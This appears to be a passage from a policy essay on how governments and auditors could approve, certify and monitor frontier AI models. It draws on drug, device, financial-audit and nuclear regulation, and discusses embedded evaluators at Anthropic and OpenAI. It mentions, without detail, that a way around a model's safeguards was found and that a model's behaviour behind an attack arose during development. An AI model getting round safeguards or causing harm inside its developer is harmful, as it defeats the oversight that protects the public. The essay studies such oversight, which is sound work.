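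The comparison with aircraft exaggerates the likely delay, since the American review lasts up to 30 days. Castro's point about foreign models is stronger, particularly if Kimi K2.7 could do what alarmed officials about Fable. His point is weakest when only one or two companies' models have an ability, because delaying those models can give everyone else time to repair their software.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, concluded from the Fable and GPT-5.6 cases that the voluntary system had become a de facto licensing system. It considers this worse in some ways than the FDA's process, which it also dislikes. Anthropic had to negotiate in private, whereas a drug company knows which agency decides, can challenge the decision, and deals with an agency whose powers Congress has limited.

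Informal approval probably also favours large companies. An audit costing a few hundred thousand dollars is a small expense for anyone who can afford to train a frontier model, but getting officials to listen is harder. Within days of the order, Anthropic's chief executive had spoken to senior officials and the company had sent technical staff to Washington. A start-up in the same position might not have known whom to call, and 18 days without its main product could have ruined it.

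People who want compulsory vetting can accept much of this criticism and still favour a licensing law. The delays and suspected favouritism occurred without one, so declining to pass one does not prevent them. Days before the order, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment showed unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. Anthropic repeated the point while complying with the order. In May, Hatheway wanted independent testing with consequences and warned that a review designed with the companies would not be independent. Cato also wants Congress to set the rules, though narrower ones.

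A statute would not remove political pressure, because presidents can pressure licensing agencies too. But it could require officials to state their reasons, so they would need a technical excuse for a refusal based on a grudge, and experts could examine that excuse. A statute could also make matters worse by giving a hostile administration a power that courts would uphold, whereas the Fable order was at least open to legal challenge.

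### Setting the bar by what a mistake costs

A well-run authority would still have to decide how strict to be. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat asked this about medicines in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019). Drug trials conventionally use a threshold at which a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck, whether the disease is mild or fatal. The researchers worked out a separate threshold for each disease:

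1. They estimated the harm of approving an ineffective drug, mainly its side effects.
2. They estimated the harm of refusing an effective one, which is larger when the disease is deadlier.
3. They added the cost of the trial itself, since a larger trial exposes more people to the worse treatment.
4. They chose the size of trial and the pass mark that made the total expected harm as small as possible.

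For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the best threshold was roughly 24% to 28%, about ten times as lenient as the convention. Dying patients lose far more when an effective drug fails its trial than when a useless one passes. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best threshold was 1.2% to 1.5%, stricter than the convention. A single threshold therefore could not suit both groups of patients.

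The same reasoning applies to the earlier example, in which an approver gives danger scores to 100 unsafe applications and 900 safe ones. The approver should let an application through when approving it has a lower expected harm than refusing it, so the best cut-off score depends on how much worse a false approval is than a false refusal.

| Harm of a false approval, compared with a false refusal | Best cut-off | Unsafe systems approved | Safe systems refused |
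|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 2.10 | 50 | 16 |
| 5 times as great | 1.33 | 22 | 83 |
| 100 times as great | −0.10 | 1 | 485 |

The first row closely resembles the approver that looked lax earlier, with its cut-off of 2.05. If wrongly approving a system does as much harm as wrongly refusing one, that approver is not lax. In the last row, where the risk is catastrophic, the authority refuses more than half of the safe systems to stop all but one of the unsafe ones, and this is still its best choice unless it gets better information.

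For medicines, researchers can take the second estimate from data on deaths and disability. Nobody has comparable figures for Heron, and a small change in the assumed chance of a disaster could move the cut-off from one row to another. Adding up harm also leaves out who bears the risk. A patient with pancreatic cancer may gain or lose from the drug she takes, but the victim of an AI-assisted attack on a hospital may never have used Heron.

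The model suggests that an authority should judge different uses of a system separately. It could let hospitals use Heron for paperwork under a lenient threshold and set a much stricter one for unrestricted hacking tools. Anthropic roughly followed this logic when it released the same AI model as Fable for the public and Mythos for selected defenders. The arrangement depends on the safeguards that separate the two versions, which is why a way around them alarmed officials.

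### How strictness changes who applies

The threshold calculation treats the set of applications as fixed, but in Carpenter and Ting's model, changing the standard also changes that set. A company applies only if the value of approval, multiplied by the chance of approval, exceeds the cost of testing and applying.

Suppose an application costs $10 million and approval is worth $40 million to a large company. The company will apply if its chance of approval is above 25%. Under a mild standard, an unsafe product has a 50% chance of approval, so the company applies. Under a stricter standard, the chance drops to 20%, so the company does not apply and the regulator never has to catch the product.

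Now suppose approval is worth only $12 million to a small company, which therefore needs at least an 83% chance of approval to justify applying. Its product is safe and has a 95% chance under the mild standard but only 80% under the strict one, so the strict standard drives this company away too. Because the company never applies, its product does not appear in any count of refusals. An authority that looked only at its files might conclude that applications had improved.

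Carpenter and Ting's results also depend on how long companies can experiment before applying. When testing time is short, false approvals are more common among companies that can test cheaply, which tend to be large, and false refusals are more common among small ones. When it is long, the pattern reverses. They developed the model with drugs in mind, and an AI developer's costs may work differently. Still, the model gives a reason to watch whether hurried reviews wrongly refuse newcomers.

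An unpredictable approver also changes how developers behave. Anthropic had told the government about Fable in advance and let officials test its safeguards, yet it lost the model three days after release. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, quoted by Nolan, warned that the order could discourage developers from being open with the government about their models. Kessler drew a different lesson, telling Congress that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed away from the voluntary review. Both could be right, since fear of an export order may lead developers to submit their models but say as little as they can about the flaws they have found.

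## Which safeguards against failed approvals work?

Choosing the right level of strictness does not help an authority whose auditors hide or miss faults. The evidence for safeguards against those failures is very uneven. Accountants have worked under outside inspection for more than 20 years, while evaluators began working inside AI companies only in autumn 2026.

### Inspecting the auditors

One safeguard against lax auditors is to have someone check their work. The PIP breast implant scandal led the EU to strengthen its checks on notified bodies, the organisations that certify medical devices. Each country had supervised its own, so one lax authority could let dangerous products into the whole EU. From 2013, experts from the European Commission and other member states joined national officials on inspections.

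The EU had about 80 notified bodies for medical devices in 2012 and fewer than 60 by 2018. Some lost their designation, while others merged or gave up the work. These totals don't show that some of the remaining bodies lost permission to assess certain devices. The fall suggests that weak bodies could no longer be sure of keeping their status, but it isn't evidence that devices became safer.

A 2017 regulation added rules aimed at specific failures. Notified bodies must visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years, which PIP's notified body never did. A lead auditor generally cannot audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row, which should limit the familiarity that seemed to make FDA inspections less effective.

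The reform also delayed approvals because every notified body had to apply again under the new regulation, and the first one qualified only in January 2019. Manufacturers often waited more than a year for a certificate. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for existing devices, in some cases to 2028, because it feared that hospitals would run short of them.

Financial auditing provides better evidence that inspecting auditors works. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect firms that audit listed companies. Its inspectors pick some of a firm's past audits and check whether the auditors gathered enough evidence. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors the board could inspect with auditors in places, including China, where governments kept its inspectors out. Those it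 could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits.

Auditors may issue more warnings simply because they are more nervous, and countries that admitted inspectors may differ in other ways from those that did not. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, addressed the first problem by examining clients whose accounts contained errors. When the board had found more faults in an auditor's work on financial controls, the auditor later issued more warnings about these clients, so the extra warnings were probably justified. Audit fees also rose.

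Companies kept choosing and paying their auditors throughout, so the studies suggest that oversight can improve audits even if clients still pay. The Gujarat trial could not show this because it tested its reforms in combination.

Oversight stops working if auditors know what the inspectors will look at. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, partly by hiring one of the board's employees. KPMG staff improved the files for those audits before the inspectors arrived. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. The board is also expensive. Its budget was nearly $400 million in 2025, which listed companies and brokers fund through compulsory fees.

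California has adopted a lighter form of this oversight for AI. Under the law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state can suspend an independent verification organisation for conflicts of interest, false statements or conduct that casts doubt on its competence. The organisation must report every year on its methods and funding. But the law does not require the state to recheck any of the organisation's audits, whereas the PCAOB studies support oversight that includes rechecking.

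### What an AI auditor has to know

Competence rules address the problem of poorly informed auditors. The most detailed ones for AI are in ISO/IEC 42006 (2025), an international standard for firms that certify AI management systems, which are the policies and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work.

Each auditor needs at least:

- an education equivalent to a university degree
- four years' work in information technology or data protection, and one year related to AI
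- 24 hours of audit training
- ten days of auditing, or three full audits, in the last five years

Together, the members of the audit team must also understand the client's technology and industry, so an expert in image recognition should not assess a chatbot company alone.

Under other rules, a certifier cannot advise its clients on managing AI, carry out their internal audits, or outsource certification work. Before starting, it must ask which confidential records the client will withhold. If it cannot do a proper audit without them, it must not begin until the client provides access. A similar rule might have made the FAA ask for Boeing's internal safety analysis. However, the client pays the certifier, which decides what counts as a proper audit.

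These requirements cover auditors' backgrounds rather than how many faults they find. The factory audits give some reason to expect that training in inspection helps, but nobody has shown that auditors who meet this standard are better at spotting dangerous AI practices. A direct test would be to plant faults in a company's records and see which auditors notice them.

Even a perfect audit under the standard would certify only how a developer manages risk, not the model itself. Heron's developer could earn a certificate by having a sensible procedure for assessing risks, following it and keeping good records, even if its tests had missed Heron's ability to break into hospital networks. To prevent one misunderstanding, the standard requires every certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, but a customer who sees only the company's announcement will not read that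 statement.

The organisations promoting the standard have interests of their own. BSI (2025), Britain's national standards body, warned of a "wild west" of unchecked AI auditors when it published the British edition, and it also sells certification. In September 2025, UKAS, the accreditation service that the Grenfell inquiry criticised for weak assessments, listed BSI among seven certifiers close to accreditation for AI management systems, with 12 more in progress. UKAS says it is watching certifiers at work in four countries, and it should learn more from this than from their paperwork.

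The British government thought it was too early to accredit AI auditors more broadly. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted 524 companies in Britain that offered AI assurance, a broad term for checking and demonstrating that AI systems are trustworthy. Independent firms made up a fairly small part of the market. According to the law firm Wiggin (2025), the government concluded in the roadmap that the field was too new for general rules on what makes an assurance company competent. Tech Monitor reports that the government also decided against certifying the assurance process itself for now because doing so would be too complex, slow and expensive.

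Instead, the roadmap proposed a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, which might eventually lead to professional certification. This avoids officially approving methods that may not work. The Grenfell certificates were dangerous partly because builders trusted them. But a voluntary code does little to stop a careless firm from selling audits in the meantime. The department also hoped the industry could grow from about £1 billion in 2024 to £18.8 billion by 2035, which may make it hesitate to close weak firms.

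### When the government should do the judging

If private auditors are likely to be lax or lack access to secret information, the government can examine the most dangerous products itself. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies in the nine American industries they studied tended to do more of the work when the information was sensitive, when checking a company's claims was expensive, when the risks were uncertain, and when failure could hurt outsiders. Public bodies were also more involved where a few companies dominated the market.

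Frontier AI meets all of these conditions to some extent. Stein and colleagues therefore want public bodies to take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. They propose that private firms could handle tests that use only the model's inputs and outputs. Private firms could also audit company governance and security, which other industries already know how to do. Stein and colleagues suggest drawing private auditors from a pool and assigning them by expertise.

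This division of labour is sensible, but the comparison offers little evidence that it works. Stein and colleagues ranked the industries by how they organise audits, not by how many dangerous products passed them. They also classified aviation as an industry with heavy public involvement, yet the FAA delegated most of the certification work on the 737 MAX. An agency can be formally responsible for judging evidence without having the staff to do it.

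Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU could need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI, many more than the American testing centre can afford. They propose covering part of the cost with industry fees.

California's existing law on frontier models, SB 53, leaves more to the companies, which design and publish their own safety frameworks and must report serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, supports this approach as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules. Otherwise, officials may write bad rules into law or wait until after a disaster to act. The report also recommends that California strengthen outside evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

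In "trust but verify", verifying is the harder part. If the company chooses what to measure and the state has few people who can check, officials will mostly learn what the company wanted to tell them. The pool of experts is also small. For example, one of the report's own authors has since moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI. That does not discredit their work, but a state that wants independent experts will be recruiting from the same small group as AI companies.

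A week after the report came out, California officials proposed going further. The recommendations in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) would have the state set minimum standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The proposals are not law, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation from January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

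State-set standards would remove one weakness of SB 53, which lets a company pass by following rules that it made too weak. But the state would need to know which rules are adequate. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a software trade association, opposed even the voluntary auditor laws because they could conflict with national and international standards that are still developing.

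### Making auditors pay for mistakes

Liability gives an auditor a reason to look for faults even when no official is checking its work. If patients can sue a certifier for approving dangerous implants, leniency becomes more expensive.

The lawsuits against TÜV Rheinland, PIP's notified body, show how slowly liability can work. In 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the EU's rules on medical devices were meant to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide whether patients could sue a notified body. In June of that year, Germany's highest civil court rejected one woman's claim. In February 2020, it accepted in another case that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients, and sent that case back to a lower court.

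French courts also reached conflicting decisions. A court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court disagreed in 2015, and the Paris appeal court found the company negligent in 2021, 11 years after inspectors uncovered the fraud. A certifier deciding how carefully to check a file will probably give little weight to a judgment that may come a decade later.

Liability also cannot cost an auditor more than it has. If Heron caused $1 billion of damage and its evaluator had $20 million, the evaluator would lose the same amount as if the damage had been $20 million. Compulsory insurance could help, particularly if insurers charged careless auditors more. ISO/IEC 42006 requires certifiers to have insurance or an equivalent for failures in certifying the management system, but specifies that this is not product liability cover. A hospital harmed by Heron might therefore get nothing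 from it.

Heavy liability could also drive away good evaluators. To protect itself, a small nonprofit might refuse to examine the most dangerous models, or write a report so full of exclusions that no court could hold it liable. Either response would leave the authority less informed. It would make more sense to punish auditors for hiding a fault or skipping a promised test than for missing an ability that nobody knew how to test for.

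California's law deals with the developer's liability instead. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* calls the exact meaning unclear but expects an audit might count in the developer's favour. It could also count against a developer that ignored the auditor's warning.

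Under this cautious compromise, a developer gains something from an audit but cannot use the report to end a lawsuit, so it still has reason to fix faults the auditor missed. The law also forbids making an auditor's fee depend on the result, but it cannot prevent the developer from hiring a different auditor next time.

### Private certifiers that compete

A stronger legal shield would persuade more developers to accept audits, but would also make a lax certificate more valuable. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes such a shield. Developers could opt in to oversight by a private body authorised by the government. If the body certified that they met a heightened standard of care, they would be protected from ordinary injury claims over customers' misuse of their models. The government would authorise several bodies and let them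 compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance.

Ball doubts that a central regulator could adapt quickly enough, and nobody yet knows which safety practices work best, so he would rather try several at once. He would also certify the company instead of each model, because developers update models almost weekly. A company-wide certificate could cover internal use and later changes, which an audit of Heron before release would miss.

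The objection is that developers would choose the most lenient certifier. Competition seems to have made New York's garages and the bond-rating agencies more lenient, because the people paying them wanted a good result. An AI developer seeking legal protection would want one too.

An invented example shows what it would take to prevent this. Suppose protection is worth $50 million a year to a developer, and meeting a certifier's demands costs $20 million if the certifier is strict and $5 million if it is lax. The developer gains $30 million from the strict certifier and $45 million from the lax one. If the government withdrew protection from every client of a certifier it caught being lax, the developer would prefer the strict certifier only if the chance of losing protection this way exceeded 30% a year. At 30%, the lax certifier's protection is worth an average of $35 million, or $30 million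 after subtracting the $5 million cost, which equals the gain from the strict certifier.

Ball includes safeguards against a "race to the bottom" in private certification. But any such safeguard needs a government body that can recognise lax certification of frontier AI. That body might need fewer staff than a regulator that tested every model, though they would need much of the same expertise.

Competition among certifiers could raise standards if they had to satisfy those who would suffer from a mistake. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured, so it lost money when one exploded. A certifier of Heron that had to pay part of any damage would have a similar reason to be strict. Removing the developer's liability without transferring it to anyone else would weaken the incentive to be strict.

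The nonprofit Fathom has backed this approach. Ball was a fellow there when he published his proposal, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of the California bill. The enacted law is much weaker than Ball's proposal because it gives developers no immunity.

### Approvals that can change

Fixed approvals fail when the product changes or new evidence appears. An authority can address this by approving changes in advance, allowing release in stages, setting an expiry date or revoking permission.

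The FDA gives advance approval through predetermined change control plans. In a plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. For example, a manufacturer of software that detects tumours in scans might plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner and release the update only if it finds at least 95% of tumours in a fixed set of scans.

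This reduces the FDA's workload and gives the manufacturer less reason to disguise a large change as a small one. But the FDA still depends on the manufacturer's honesty, because the manufacturer runs the later tests. The plan also works only for changes that someone can specify in advance. Heron's developer could plan for faster answers or stricter filters, but adding the browser would change what Heron could do and should require a new review. A useful rule for frontier models would therefore list the changes that cancel an approval, such as new tools, weaker safeguards or substantial further training.

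Staged release helps catch accidents that testers are likely to miss but that become visible with more users. If a fault harms one user in 10,000 and users report the harm, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 10% chance of revealing it, while a trial with 50,000 will almost certainly reveal it. Staged release reveals much less about criminal misuse, because the trusted partners who get early access are not the people most likely to misuse the model.

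Expiry dates force a new decision even if nobody has reported a problem. The EU's four-year limit for AI certificates would be far too long for a frontier model, whose developer may replace it within months. A very short limit would bring back the workload problem, and tired officials might renew approvals without much thought. Officials would probably use their time better by doing frequent short reviews of what has changed, with a full review after any major change.

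Approvals can be hard to revoke. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011 on preliminary evidence. A larger trial in 2019 found no benefit, and the agency's staff proposed withdrawing approval in 2020. The manufacturer objected, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023. An authority that approves a product early on the promise of better evidence later may struggle to act on that evidence, because by then the company has revenue, customers and lawyers to defend the product.

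Fable shows the opposite danger, since the government forced its withdrawal within hours but never published convincing reasons. California's November recommendations would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and require companies to have verified ways of carrying it out. This power needs published conditions for its use and a prompt review afterwards, or it could lead to another dispute like the one over Fable. Shutdown orders also would not work on open-weight models.

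### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. This helps when evaluators would otherwise see only what the developer hands over, a problem that better pre-release testing cannot fix.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. A dangerous model may do harm inside the company long before release, and the risk also depends on how well staff monitor it and respond to warnings. Apollo is an evaluator and gains from more external testing, but the sequence of events supports its main point.

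On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised to do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, reports that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access.

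| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which evaluators can publicly challenge |
| 3 (METR) | Close to an employee's | Similar to level 2 |

Six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or Anthropic's practices. METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction without revealing what the company removed.

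These terms improve on four days of access to a nearly finished model. Evaluators can look for records that nobody thought to send them, and readers would at least learn from a public dispute over redactions that something was missing. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what reviewers could publish. The company can still choose its evaluators, and SecureBio, at the first level, cannot publish unfavorable findings without permission.

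Evaluators have also objected to some of the choices. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which a group of them argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture would not meet that standard, because it has run a joint business group with Anthropic since a deal in December 2025.

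OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but argues that this first phase does not provide the employee-level access that Altman promised. He thinks this phase may satisfy OpenAI's looser commitment under the White House accord. The agreements could lead to fuller access or become the most that OpenAI offers.

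Experience in older industries suggests what may go wrong. American bank regulators have long stationed examiners at the largest banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the finance professor David Beim reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and found that its staff were often too deferential to the banks and reluctant to speak up. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also stations inspectors at reactor sites, and it limits how long they can stay at one plant to keep them objective.

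Inspectors who work on site can also miss problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through almost the full thickness of the reactor vessel's steel lid. The corrosion had developed over years while federal inspectors were based at the plant. Six METR employees at Anthropic could miss a danger in the same way, especially if its signs are scattered through millions of records.

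Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims for evaluators to publicly verify or disprove, which would narrow the evaluators' task. For example, six people could test the claim "Our monitoring covers every internal use of Heron" by looking for uses that are not monitored. Others should help choose the claims, because a developer choosing alone may leave out those it cannot support. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings don't affect the company's decisions. Anthropic or OpenAI can still release a model after an embedded evaluator publishes a warning about it.
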